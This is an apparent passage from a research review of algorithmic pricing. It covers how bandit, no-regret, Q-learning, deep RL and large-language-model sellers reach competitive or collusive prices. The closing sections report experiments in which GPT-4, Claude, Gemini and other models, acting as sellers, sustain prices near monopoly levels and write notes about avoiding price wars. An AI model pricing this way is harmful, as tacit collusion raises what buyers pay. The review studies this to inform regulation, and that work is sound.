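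Chance can also decide whether prices end up near the competitive or the monopoly level. Baek and colleagues simulated a market with a competitive price of 0.67 and a monopoly price of 1. When both sellers experimented around 0.66, roughly a quarter of 2,500 runs stayed near the competitive price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. In calculations for ten sellers whose initial averages came from a shared range, 79% of the ranges led to an average price above the competitive level. Across all ranges, the average price varied from 0.652, just below that level, to 1.

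They then applied the method to a simulated rental market based on central Boston, with 801 representative homes and 920 representative households. Each home had a separate seller, which fitted a demand curve to that home's own rents. The researchers chose costs that made the observed rents exactly competitive, and monopoly rents were then about 25% higher. After 50 rounds of experiments and 450 rounds of setting rents from the estimated curves, median rents were above the competitive level for most of the starting points they tried. Most of the increase came in the first 50 rounds after the experiments ended.

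Rents rose least when landlords experimented with prices around the competitive level. The simulation treats observed rents as competitive, so landlords who tested prices close to what they already charged would have caused little increase. Larger increases required landlords to experiment together at noticeably lower or higher rents. The simulation also cannot show whether actual Boston rents are too high, because it assumes they are not.

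### Prices that keep varying independently

Sellers in that model stop experimenting once they start to follow their estimates. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, by Yuhang Wu and Assaf Zeevi, examines what happens if they keep adding small random changes to their prices. Demand is again linear, with random swings, and each seller refits its estimated demand line every round.

If the random changes fade quickly enough, average prices settle, but at a level that differs from run to run. Wu and Zeevi simulated a duopoly with a competitive price of 1.56 and a monopoly price of 2.08. When both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive price.

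If the random changes never fade, prices converge to the competitive level. The correlation in the sellers' records depends on how much of the total variation is shared. Once prices settle, they stop moving together, but the independent changes keep adding up. Suppose shared movements account for half of the variation after 1,000 rounds, so that ρ is 0.5 and the price is 4. If the shared movements then stopped, they would account for only 9% of the variation after 10,000 rounds, and the price would fall to 3.44. The actual decline would be slower, because both prices fall together, which adds to the shared variation.

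Wu and Zeevi prove convergence under a condition that limits the effect of rivals' prices relative to the strength of the experiments. The condition seems much stricter than necessary. Their simulations violated it by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 in all 18 markets, and prices still approached the competitive level at the predicted speed.

Permanent experiments cost money, because the seller keeps charging prices slightly different from the one it estimates to be best. The loss per round is b times the variance of the random changes. In the running example, changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 cost 0.02 a round, or about 0.1% of the competitive profit. Changes five times as large would correct the seller's estimate of the slope sooner but cost 25 times as much.

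### Which assumptions separate the results

The papers agree on the bias itself. They differ mainly in how prices vary over time:

| | Source of price variation | Where prices settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | A short initial history, with no random demand | Many levels, depending on the history |
| Hansen and colleagues | Experiments that follow a rule based on past profits | Up to the monopoly price with little noise, competitive with a lot |
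| Baek and colleagues | Independent experiments at the start only | Above the competitive price if the sellers start on the same side of their best replies |
| Wu and Zeevi, fading experiments | Independent changes that shrink over time | A range of levels that differ from run to run |
| Wu and Zeevi, permanent experiments | Independent changes that continue at full size | The competitive price |

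The results of Baek and colleagues and of Wu and Zeevi are therefore compatible. A correlation can still develop after sellers experiment independently at the start, but it will eventually be diluted if they keep doing so. Random demand helps bring prices down in the UCB simulations because it makes the sellers try different prices at different times, but it is not enough by itself.

Two other papers fit this pattern, as Baek and colleagues describe them. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study sellers that change their prices at random in every round. Prices reach the competitive level if these changes are independent across sellers, and end up higher if they are correlated. A conjectural variation is a seller's belief about how far its rival will follow a price change. In the running example, fitting the slope −(b − cρ) has the same effect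 as believing that the rival will match a fraction ρ of any change. Wu and Zeevi point out that they derive convergence from the learning process, whereas Light and Wang assume that the correlation between sellers' prices settles down.

Lin and Sarıtaç (2025), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, give a stability condition under which sellers that ignore their rivals' prices reach the competitive price. They find that prices can be higher if the sellers' experiments are correlated or if one seller updates its price faster than the other. The difference in speed is a separate cause, so the correlation between initial experiments does not account for it.

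In a real market, a seller's prices also change for reasons other than experiments. Changes in its own costs or stock would presumably act like independent experiments, while changes in costs that all sellers share would make their prices move together. An investigator trying to judge whether this bias is raising prices would need to know whether each seller's demand model includes its rivals' prices and how much of the seller's price variation is independent of theirs.

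### Whether sellers would choose to ignore their rivals

In the running example, two oblivious sellers that settle at the monopoly price earn 25 each, compared with 22.2 under competition. Hansen and colleagues suggest that firms may therefore have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified".

Wu and Zeevi argue that this arrangement would not last, because each seller gains by experimenting more than its rival. The derivation assumed equal variances, but suppose instead that one seller's prices vary twice as widely as the other's, with a correlation of 0.5. The first seller estimates a slope of −1.75 and the second a slope of −1, when the true slope is −2. The seller that experiments more has the more accurate estimate and can respond better to its rival's price. Wu and Zeevi prove that if one seller's price variation keeps growing relative to everyone else's, its average loss from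 mispricing disappears, while the others' losses generally persist. They expect sellers to respond by experimenting more and more, until all of them experiment permanently and prices become competitive.

A seller can avoid most of this cost by including its rivals' prices in its demand model. It then learns the true slope and can experiment less over time. Under Wu and Zeevi's conditions, prices reach the competitive level if every seller does this. In a mixed market, sellers that model their rivals earn the competitive profit on average, while those that ignore their rivals earn slightly less because they have to keep experimenting. Wu and Zeevi conclude that modelling rivals is the better choice whatever the others do.

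That conclusion depends on oblivious sellers experimenting permanently. If two of them stopped and settled at 5, each would earn more than two informed sellers earn against each other. Wu and Zeevi rule this out because each seller has an incentive to experiment more than its rival. They give an informal argument, not a proof, that sellers would therefore end up experimenting permanently. They also consider matching experiment schedules unlikely without explicit coordination, but sellers that license the same software could easily have them.

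A firm may also have less incentive to experiment when its rivals track its prices. *Dynamic Learning in Strategic Pricing Games* (Stern and Birge, 2020) points out that a firm that varies its prices informs its competitors as well as itself, which may make learning less valuable. This doesn't apply to an oblivious rival, which ignores the firm's prices, but it could discourage experiments once some sellers start tracking the others.

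## Learning rules that lead to competitive prices

The oblivious sellers of the previous section keep their prices high because they misjudge what a lower price would have earned. Some learning rules have a proven guarantee against this mistake. When every seller in the standard market uses a rule with the right kind of guarantee, prices end up close to the competitive level. This result may not hold if even one seller uses a different kind of rule.

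### Regret and related properties

A seller's *external regret* is the extra profit that the best single price would have earned against the prices its rivals actually charged:

**regret after T rounds = max_p Σ_t π_t(p) − Σ_t π_t(p_t)**.

Here p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and π_t(p) is the profit it would have earned in that round at price p. If a seller earned 25 over 100 rounds but would have earned 29 at the best constant price, 1.60, its regret is 4. A no-regret learner is a rule whose regret per round falls to zero whatever its rivals do. The comparison holds the rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted to a different price.

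*Swap regret* is stricter, because it allows for changing each of the seller's prices separately. Suppose both sellers charged 1.92 in 100 rounds of the standard duopoly. If one of them had charged 1.66 in those rounds, it would have earned 0.412 a round instead of 0.337, so its swap regret is at least 7.5, whatever it earned in other rounds. *Internal regret* is nearly the same, but allows for replacing only one price with one other.

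A program with a *mean-based* rule almost never charges a price that would have earned clearly less profit, averaged over all past rounds, than some other price. If the rival charged 1.92 in half of those rounds and 1.47 in the other half, a price of 1.66 would have earned an average profit of 0.30 and a price of 1.92 only 0.23, so the program almost never charges 1.92.

Nisan and Zerah wanted a weaker requirement that more programs would meet. A price is θ-dominated if a single other price would have earned more in all but a fraction θ of past rounds. A learning rule is *domination-avoiding* if, for any small share of rounds, such as 1%, there is some θ above 0 for which a program using the rule charges θ-dominated prices in at most that share of rounds in the long run. For example, if 1.66 would have earned more than 1.92 in 9,999 of the last 10,000 rounds, the program should rarely charge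 1.92.

Several standard programs are mean-based and therefore domination-avoiding. One is multiplicative weights, which gives each price a weight, raises the weight according to what the price would have earned, and picks each price with probability proportional to its weight. This requires the profit that every price would have earned. Another, Exp3, which did better than Q-learning in *Artificial Collusion*, uses only the profits from the prices it charged. It scales up the profit from prices it seldom charges, which makes its estimates correct on average. Rules that guarantee low swap regret are never mean-based, but Nisan and Zerah prove that they are all domination-avoiding.

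The UCB programs from the previous section have neither property, because they kept charging the high price in the prisoner's dilemma even though the low price would have earned more in every round.

### How high prices drop out under logit demand

Suppose no seller in the standard duopoly ever charges more than 1.92. The best reply to 1.92 is 1.66, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still, so a price of 1.66 earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges. If the rival charges 1.47, for example, a price of 1.66 earns 0.19 and a price of 1.92 earns 0.12. Two domination-avoiding programs will therefore learn almost never to charge more than 1.66.

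This changes which prices make sense. A price of 1.62 might have been worth charging against a rival above 1.66, but such a rival has become rare. The best reply to 1.66 is 1.55, so prices between 1.55 and 1.66 now do worse than 1.55 in nearly every round, and the programs drop them too. Continuing in this way gives upper limits of

1.92, 1.66, 1.55, 1.51, 1.49, 1.48 and so on towards 1.47,

which is the competitive price. Low prices drop out in the same manner. If no seller goes below the cost of 1.00, the lower limits are 1.32, 1.41, 1.45, 1.46 and so on. Game theorists call the procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. The programs don't carry it out deliberately or know the demand formula, but their records make one layer of prices after another look bad.

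Nisan and Zerah prove the result for two equal sellers and any finite list of prices that spans the competitive price, p^N. Their proof rules out prices one at a time. While the highest remaining price is above a threshold slightly over p^N, the next price down earns more against every price the rival might still charge, so the highest price can be removed. The lowest prices are removed in the same way until they reach a threshold just below p^N. The two thresholds are at most two grid steps apart, so the programs' prices end up within two steps of the competitive price in all but a vanishing share of rounds. On a very fine grid, the distance shrinks to about one step.

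With the 15 prices of the standard experiment, these thresholds are about 1.44 and 1.507. They rule out the twelve highest prices and the lowest one, leaving only 1.466 and 1.505, which are also the two competitive prices on this grid without any learning or punishment. Nisan and Zerah also ran multiplicative weights and a related no-regret rule on such a grid for a million rounds, and prices settled at the competitive level.

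The theorem has limited application to noisy markets because, in the model, a seller's profit depends only on the two prices. If demand also varies randomly, a price of 1.92 may by luck earn more than 1.66 in a third of all rounds. It is then no longer dominated in Nisan and Zerah's sense, even though its average profit is lower, so the program can keep charging it and still meet their definition.

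### Other demand models and the speed of convergence

Bichler and colleagues prove a similar result for mean-based rules that does allow for random swings in profit. It also covers any number of equal sellers, who may enter the market at different times. They show that play converges to prices that are a best reply to some pattern of rivals' prices drawn from the same surviving set. What remains depends on demand:

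| Demand | Prices that can survive |
|---|---|
| Cheapest seller takes the whole market | The lowest listed price above cost |
| Linear | The two listed prices on either side of p^N |
| Logit | From the lowest to the highest competitive price on the grid |

None of these theorems guarantees convergence within a useful time. Each layer disappears only after the previous one has become a negligible part of the record, so each stage may take many times as long as the one before. To allow for this, a proof in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* for mean-based sellers of identical goods includes a factor of k³ for each of the k possible prices in its bound on the number of rounds. With 20 prices, these factors multiply to 20^60, or about 10^78.

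Simulated sellers reach competitive prices much faster. In a linear market tested by Bichler and colleagues, multiplicative weights reached the competitive level almost immediately. The mean-based version of Exp3 took noticeably longer because it learns only from the profits of the prices it charges. Its exploration also fades very slowly, which Bichler and colleagues consider impractical. They used a variant with constant exploration for most of their experiments. That variant is not mean-based, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

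They matched this variant with a simple random explorer, a version of UCB, and Thompson sampling, which picks prices according to how likely each is to be the best. The sellers chose among 21 prices over 250,000 rounds in five duopolies, including two where their costs or demand differed. Prices stayed well above the competitive level only when UCB played against itself, and even then the outcome varied widely between runs. Prices ended slightly above the competitive level when UCB played against the random explorer, and close to it in the other mixed pairs. With more than three sellers, prices fell considerably even when all of them used UCB. This is good evidence that convergence doesn't require the exact mean-based property, at least in simple markets with constant demand.

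### Why low external regret is not enough

Low external regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices. Nisan and Zerah show this in a logit market with no outside good, where buyers always purchase from one of the two sellers. With cost 0 and μ = 1, the competitive price is 2 and each seller earns 1 per round. Suppose instead that both sellers charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the eleventh. Each always serves half the market, so it earns 1.5 per round at the price of 3 and 15 at the price of 30, an average of 2.73.

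A seller that switched to a constant price a little under 3 would do well in the ordinary rounds but much less well than it could in the expensive one, and would earn 1.66 on average. The best constant price is about 26.75, which would earn almost nothing in ordinary rounds but 2.34 on average. Neither seller has any external regret, although both charge far more than the competitive price. Nisan and Zerah prove that patterns like this, which game theorists call coarse correlated equilibria, exist for any target price, however high.

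This pattern gives a seller high swap regret. If the seller charged 26.75 whenever it now charges 30 and kept its other prices the same, it would earn 25.75 in each of those rounds instead of 15. A seller using a rule with low swap regret would make this change, and the arrangement would end.

The theorem shows that some no-regret programs can sustain such prices, but not that ordinary ones would learn them. Both sellers have to switch between 3 and 30 in the same rounds, and in Nisan and Zerah's own simulations the standard no-regret rules led to competitive prices. Whether high prices are possible without regret also depends on demand. Bichler and colleagues searched a duopoly with linear demand and nine possible prices for the pattern furthest from competition that would leave neither seller with external regret. They found only prices near the competitive one, but they found patterns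 with much higher prices when they repeated the search with identical goods.

### High prices when only one seller learns

Suppose one seller in the standard duopoly uses a no-regret rule and the other charges 1.64 in every round. Against a constant price, a no-regret learner must end up charging its best reply, here about 1.55, in almost every round. The learner then earns 0.295 a round and its rival earns 0.237. Both earn more than the competitive profit of 0.223, and Δ is about 0.38. The rival cannot be threatening the learner, because it never reacts to the learner's prices.

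*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* proves a stronger result for identical goods. Cost is 0, buyers will pay up to 1, and the competitive price is close to 0. One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret rule. The other, the optimiser, draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, because the learner would undercut a constant price and take every buyer.

Prices stay high even if the optimiser draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 1/2 and earns 0.25. The optimiser sells whenever its draw is below 1/2 and earns 0.125 on average, so buyers pay an average of 0.375.

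The optimiser can do better by making the learner almost indifferent between many prices. Suppose it charges more than p with probability v/p, for every p between v and 1. The learner then earns v at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the highest one the most profitable. The optimiser wins whenever it draws a lower price, and earns v·ln(1/v). This is largest at v = 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74. The paper's calculations for grids of up to 200 prices agree with these figures. The general theorem guarantees much less, only that if the optimiser does at least as well as it would with uniform random prices, both sellers earn some fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however fine the grid. The paper extends this to logit demand without an outside good.

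If the learner's rule has low swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to any other program. The paper presents this as a challenge to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues, who hold that high prices come from either threats or a failure to optimise.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that the outcome is neither competitive nor collusive, because collusion needs at least two parties whose choices contribute to it. The learner faces what looks like an ordinary market with constant demand, and any good pricing program would respond the same way. Only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. Hartline adds that a regulator may find it hard to tell the optimiser from a seller that prices naively, and would have to restrain both to ensure competitive prices.

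The objection seems right about the learner, but the optimiser's position is closer to ordinary collusion than the original paper's title suggests. In the example with differentiated goods, the optimiser, which charges 1.64, could earn 0.254 by dropping to 1.50, but only until the learner cut its price too. The optimiser keeps its price up because a cut would lower its rival's later prices, which is half of a reward–punishment scheme, and the learner supplies the punishment just by adapting.

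According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. A seller can make its swap regret vanish whatever its rivals do, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes this property as essential for any legal audit of pricing programs.

### Why Q-learning escapes the guarantee

Nisan and Zerah show that remembering past prices is not enough by itself for sellers to avoid competition. If a program runs a separate domination-avoiding rule for each of finitely many situations, the combined program is also domination-avoiding. Two such programs could store both sellers' last prices, as the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues do, and would still end near the competitive price.

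In a single round of the standard duopoly, a price of 1.62 earns more than 1.78 whichever listed price the rival charges. A domination-avoiding program compares only single-round profits, so it would abandon 1.78 in every situation. A Q-learning program also counts later profits, so it can keep charging 1.78 if cuts to 1.62 tend to set off price wars. Nisan and Zerah regard the inability to give up profit now for more later as the main limitation of domination-avoiding programs, and expect sufficiently clever programs not to have it.

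Making Q-learning short-sighted does not automatically restore the guarantee. The programs that Asker and colleagues studied evaluated prices only by current profit and still settled at very high prices, because they never corrected their outdated estimates for lower prices. To be domination-avoiding, a program must evaluate prices by immediate profit and also keep reasonably accurate estimates for the prices it isn't charging.

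### Whether sellers would choose these rules

If both sellers in the standard duopoly use domination-avoiding rules, each earns about 0.223 a round, while full collusion would bring 0.337. An owner might therefore want something else. Suppose each owner can choose only between such a rule and a constant price of 1.64, and cares about long-run profit. The seller's profits are:

| | Rival learns | Rival always charges 1.64 |
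|---|---|---|
| **Seller learns** | 0.223 | 0.295 |
| **Seller always charges 1.64** | 0.237 | 0.286 |

If its rival charges a constant price, an owner earns more by learning, but if the rival learns, the owner earns more by keeping its own price constant. The two owners therefore would not both choose to learn if each knew the other's choice. One would keep its price high and let the other price just below it. The incentive to do this is weak, because it raises the owner's profit by only 6%, and each would prefer that the other did it because the learner gains far more. The owner would also have to know the demand formula and be confident about its rival's software, so both owners could easily continue to learn.

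Carissimo and colleagues simulate a much larger set of choices, though all are versions of Q-learning. Their sellers choose from seven prices and see only the rival's last price. Only one pair of settings gave neither designer a reason to change, and it kept prices slightly above the competitive level. The same settings were the best reply to most of the others, so a designer who knew little about its rival might well pick them.

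Some pairs of programs that learned or explored very little set nearly competitive prices, but both designers could have earned more by changing their settings. This fits Conjeaud's proof that owners who choose how much their programs explore always end up earning more than under competition.

In every pair where no change could make both designers better off, one program learned fast, explored often and put a high weight on future profits, while the other learned slowly, explored rarely and gave future profits little weight. The slower program earned more of the profit. In some of these pairs, one program priced largely at random and the other learned to exploit it. Similarly, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, a seller that draws its prices from a uniform distribution earns half as much as the learner but keeps prices high for both.

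Carissimo and colleagues call deliberately choosing such settings "algorithm orchestration" and argue that the law should treat it as explicit collusion. Their simulations cannot show whether a designer would prefer multiplicative weights or Exp3 to Q-learning, because neither was among the available choices. In *Artificial Collusion*, Exp3 earned more than Q-learning whichever of the two the rival used, which suggests that some designers would prefer Exp3, at least if they count profits from the first round. Little is known about which rules firms use, and Carissimo and colleagues call this the greatest limitation of their approach.

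## Deep reinforcement learning and language models as sellers

The Q-learning programs in the standard experiment took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. With one price change an hour, that is 97 years. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, calculates that the programs would still need more than three years at 30 changes an hour, the most that Amazon's software interface allowed in 2020. Hettich adds that the average product on Amazon is on sale for only 15 to 30 days. Few markets would stay the same long enough, which is a serious objection to treating the simulations as a forecast. Researchers have responded by testing whether firms could train their programs in advance and by studying programs that need far fewer rounds.

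### Training before entering the market

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise long before the programs' strategies stabilise. They also expect firms to train pricing programs in simulated markets first, much as AlphaGo practised Go against itself before it played human champions. A Go program can use nearly everything it learned in practice against a new opponent, but high profits in pricing depend on two programs having learned compatible responses, and each pair learns different ones.

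Some of this learning does carry over. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs from different sessions, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, but the programs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. When random exploration was switched back on, they regained the old level. Training in advance therefore helps a good deal, but a tenth of 850,000 rounds is still almost ten years if prices change hourly, or ten months if they change every five minutes. The new pairs also faced exactly the demand they had trained on, whereas a firm's simulation may not match the demand its program will face in the market.

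### Learning from nearby prices

Q-learning is slow partly because it learns about each of the 15 prices separately. A profit earned at 1.78 doesn't change the table entry for 1.82, although the two prices would earn almost the same. A neural network replaces the table with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each weight affects many estimates, so when the program corrects its estimate for one price in one situation, the estimates for similar prices and situations change too. Hettich's network takes both sellers' last prices as inputs and produces an estimate for each of the 15 possible prices. It has 1,647 weights, compared with 3,375 table entries.

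This method is called deep Q-learning, or DQN. Hettich's version also stores the last 5,000 rounds and learns from random samples of them, so it can learn from the same round many times. It maximises average profit per round instead of discounted profit. Frick does the same and explains that discounting works badly when rounds are very short. With a discount factor δ of 0.99 per half hour, profit a year away is multiplied by about 10^−77, so it has almost no weight. Setting δ much closer to 1 would cause numerical problems for a Q-learning table.

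Hettich ran the standard duopoly 50 times for 100,000 rounds each. Profits first fell towards the competitive level, began to rise after about 20,000 rounds, and reached an average Δ of 63% in the last 5,000. Ordinary Q-learning reached 67% in the same setting, but over a million rounds. When Hettich forced one seller to drop to the competitive price, its rival lowered its own price in the next round, and both were close to their old prices again after five rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable on average. These results depended on settings that Hettich found by searching over learning rates and the number of stored rounds. With few stored rounds, prices stayed near the competitive level.

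At 30 price changes an hour, 100,000 rounds take about four and a half months, which weakens the speed objection for the fastest markets. If sellers changed prices hourly, the same number of rounds would still take more than eleven years.

### Different algorithms in the same market

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached a very different result for the same method. They compared three kinds of program in the standard logit duopoly, with 15 prices and 20 runs each. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a neural network to adjust a pricing rule directly, in small steps.

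| Both sellers use | Rounds | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 1,000,000 | about 0.6 |
| DQN | 100,000 | about 0.1 |
| PPO | 100,000 | about 0 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that DQN resists collusion because it learns from randomly chosen past rounds, which breaks up the sequence of price and response. That can't be the whole explanation, since Hettich's programs also learned from random samples and reached 63%. Hettich's programs maximised average profit, while Deng and colleagues' maximised discounted profit, and the networks differed in size, but neither paper isolates the cause of the different results. The evidence on PPO also conflicts. Frick mentions runs in which PPO sellers passed a Δ of 80% within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did.

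Deng and colleagues also matched different programs with each other. They trained Q-learning programs for a million rounds, froze their rules, and let a new DQN or PPO program learn against them. The frozen seller charged about 1.75 to 1.80, and the new seller settled at about 1.60. The new seller earned more than the monopoly profit, while the frozen seller earned roughly the competitive profit.

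In the original experiment, by contrast, a frozen program's rival could gain almost nothing by changing its rule. The Q-learning programs trained by Deng and colleagues had apparently learned to set high prices but not to defend them, which suggests that much of their Δ of 0.6 came from poor learning rather than collusion.

A DQN seller can also exploit a Q-learning program that keeps learning, at first. In Hettich's simulations, the DQN seller earned more than the monopoly profit against such a program during the first 100,000 rounds, but after a million rounds both earned collusive profits. A faster learner may therefore delay collusion without preventing it.

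Deng and colleagues conclude that high prices are less likely when sellers use different deep learning algorithms, but their results are less clear. In one of their two tests of PPO against DQN, the PPO seller charged close to the competitive price and earned nearly the monopoly profit, while the DQN seller's price rose towards the monopoly level. Buyers who preferred the DQN seller's product therefore gained little from the PPO seller's low price.

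Adding a seller that follows a simple rule does not necessarily bring prices down. When Hettich added a third seller that always copied the lowest price of the previous round, the two DQN sellers still reached a Δ of 73%. A fixed rule is part of the environment that the other sellers learn, and it doesn't make that environment less predictable.

### Frick's soft actor-critic sellers

Soft actor-critic, the method Frick tested, uses two kinds of network. The "critic" estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation. The "actor" produces an average price and a spread, and the program draws its price at random from that distribution. The price can be anywhere in a range and is not limited to a grid. The program maximises profit while keeping a required amount of randomness, which it can concentrate in situations where the best price is uncertain.

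Frick ran the standard duopoly 100 times. After 50,000 rounds, equivalent to nearly six years of hourly pricing, the average Δ was about 30%, with sessions ranging from 10% to 60%. This average is weak evidence of collusion by itself, since two sellers choosing prices at random would have reached about 40%. Frick therefore froze the sellers' pricing rules and forced each seller in turn to make its most profitable one-round price cut.

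The cut lost money in 36% of these tests. In those cases the rival responded with a low price for one round, and the sellers then raised their prices back to the old level by matching each other. When the seller repeated the unprofitable cuts for five rounds, 83% of them stayed unprofitable. In one pair that Frick examined in detail, both sellers returned to the high price after a small price change but settled close to the competitive price after a large one. The response to the large change resembles permanent punishment, which never appeared in the standard experiment.

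In the other 64% of tests, the rival did not punish the cut or did so too weakly. The gains Frick reports are only hundredths of a percent, partly because they average one round's extra profit over 100 rounds. Suppose both sellers charge 1.56, which gives a Δ of 0.30. The best cut, to about 1.51, raises profit by 0.9% in that round, or 0.009% over 100 rounds. A seller that stayed at 1.51 against a rival that never reacted would gain the full 0.9% every round. Most of these cases therefore look like moderately high prices that a better program could undercut for a small but steady gain, rather than collusion in Harrington's sense.

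Even the 36% needs careful interpretation, because 41% of the forced cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. At such prices a seller has almost nothing to gain from a cut, so even a slight response from a rival can make the cut unprofitable. An unprofitable cut is evidence of collusion only if prices are also clearly above the competitive level.

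### Language models in the standard duopoly

A large language model needs no training in the market. It has already learned general patterns from a large amount of text, so a seller can ask it for a price in ordinary language from the first round. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether sellers using these models would also reach high prices.

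They used the standard logit duopoly with a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for each seller. In every round, the model received a text with four parts:

- an instruction to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost per unit and a price that no customer would exceed
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, with its own sales and profits
- notes on plans and insights that it had written in the previous round.

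The model then wrote down its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The text left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program, and the sellers could not communicate. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs to check that familiar-looking numbers weren't driving the results.

The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no rival. It did so in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they were erased after each round.

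Each duopoly run lasted 300 rounds, and there were 21 runs for each of two versions of the instruction. Both versions told the model to explore different strategies. One added that it should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and said that a seller who prices below a competitor usually sells more. With both versions, prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level of 1.47. The version about profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to nearly the full monopoly profit. The version about undercutting led to an average price of 1.69 and a Δ of about 0.55.

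The difference did not come from telling the model a new fact. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether pricing below the competitor would usually increase sales, it answered yes in all 20 trials with either version. They also added a statement to the second version that profit now is better than profit later. Theory predicts that less patient sellers find it harder to collude, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685.

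When one seller had the instruction about profitability and the other had the instruction about undercutting, both still priced above the competitive level. The seller with the undercutting instruction charged less than its rival and earned more. An owner who expects a rival to price high therefore has a reason to choose the undercutting instruction, even though two sellers with that instruction earn less in total than two with the profitability instruction.

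### Whether concern about price wars keeps prices high

Fish and colleagues could read the models' notes, a kind of evidence that Q-learning tables don't provide. Of the 88,419 sentences in the notes, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common with the instruction that led to higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may not determine its price, so Fish and colleagues tested the connection. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, and had it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased the model's other notes in both tests, but the price moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. Both effects are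 small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

Fish and colleagues also measured how sellers responded to each other during normal play. With the instruction about profitability, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a seller's price in the next round was about 0.010 lower, and the effect faded over several rounds. With the other instruction, the seller's price was only 0.002 lower. The researchers describe this as consistent with a reward–punishment scheme.

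The pattern fits, but the average response seems too weak to deter a price cut. In the standard duopoly, a seller that drops its price from 1.78 to 1.62 for one round gains 0.031. If its rival responded at the stronger of the two measured rates, the later losses would total only about 0.017. A rival might respond more harshly to a large cut than to ordinary price movements, but only an experiment that forces a price cut could test this. Sellers' plans to avoid price wars might instead keep prices high even though no rival would have started one. Fish and colleagues, who use the same broad definition of algorithmic collusion as Bichler and colleagues, would still count this as collusion.

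### Four sellers with models from different providers

Lee applied this design to the four-seller market described earlier, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers used the providers' cheapest models, which were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all set to the lowest available reasoning level. Lee shortened the instruction about profitability and gave the models only the last 20 rounds and their own brief notes. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds, and counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

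| Sellers | Average Δ | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
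| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Markets with a single model captured 79%, 72%, 24% and none of the monopoly gain. The GPT sellers earned so little because most of their prices drifted far above the monopoly level. The averages also combine different outcomes within a row. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price, and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

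Mixing models did not lower Δ in general. The average was 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee argues that the particular models matter more, because they open at different prices. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models rarely changed them. Markets with Gemini sellers started at higher prices and tended to stop at higher ones. GPT sellers kept adjusting throughout, and two of them were enough to keep most markets from settling.

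The evidence for individual mixtures is weaker. With 20 runs per combination, none of the seven mixing effects remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed sign between the two batches of runs Lee collected a day apart. The market with one of each model gave the most consistent result, with a Δ in both batches about 0.38 below the average of the four single-model markets.

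The seller that kept prices high usually earned less than sellers that charged slightly less. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. As a result, the Gemini sellers had an individual Δ of 0.59 and the DeepSeek sellers 0.87. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and its followers profit by charging slightly less.

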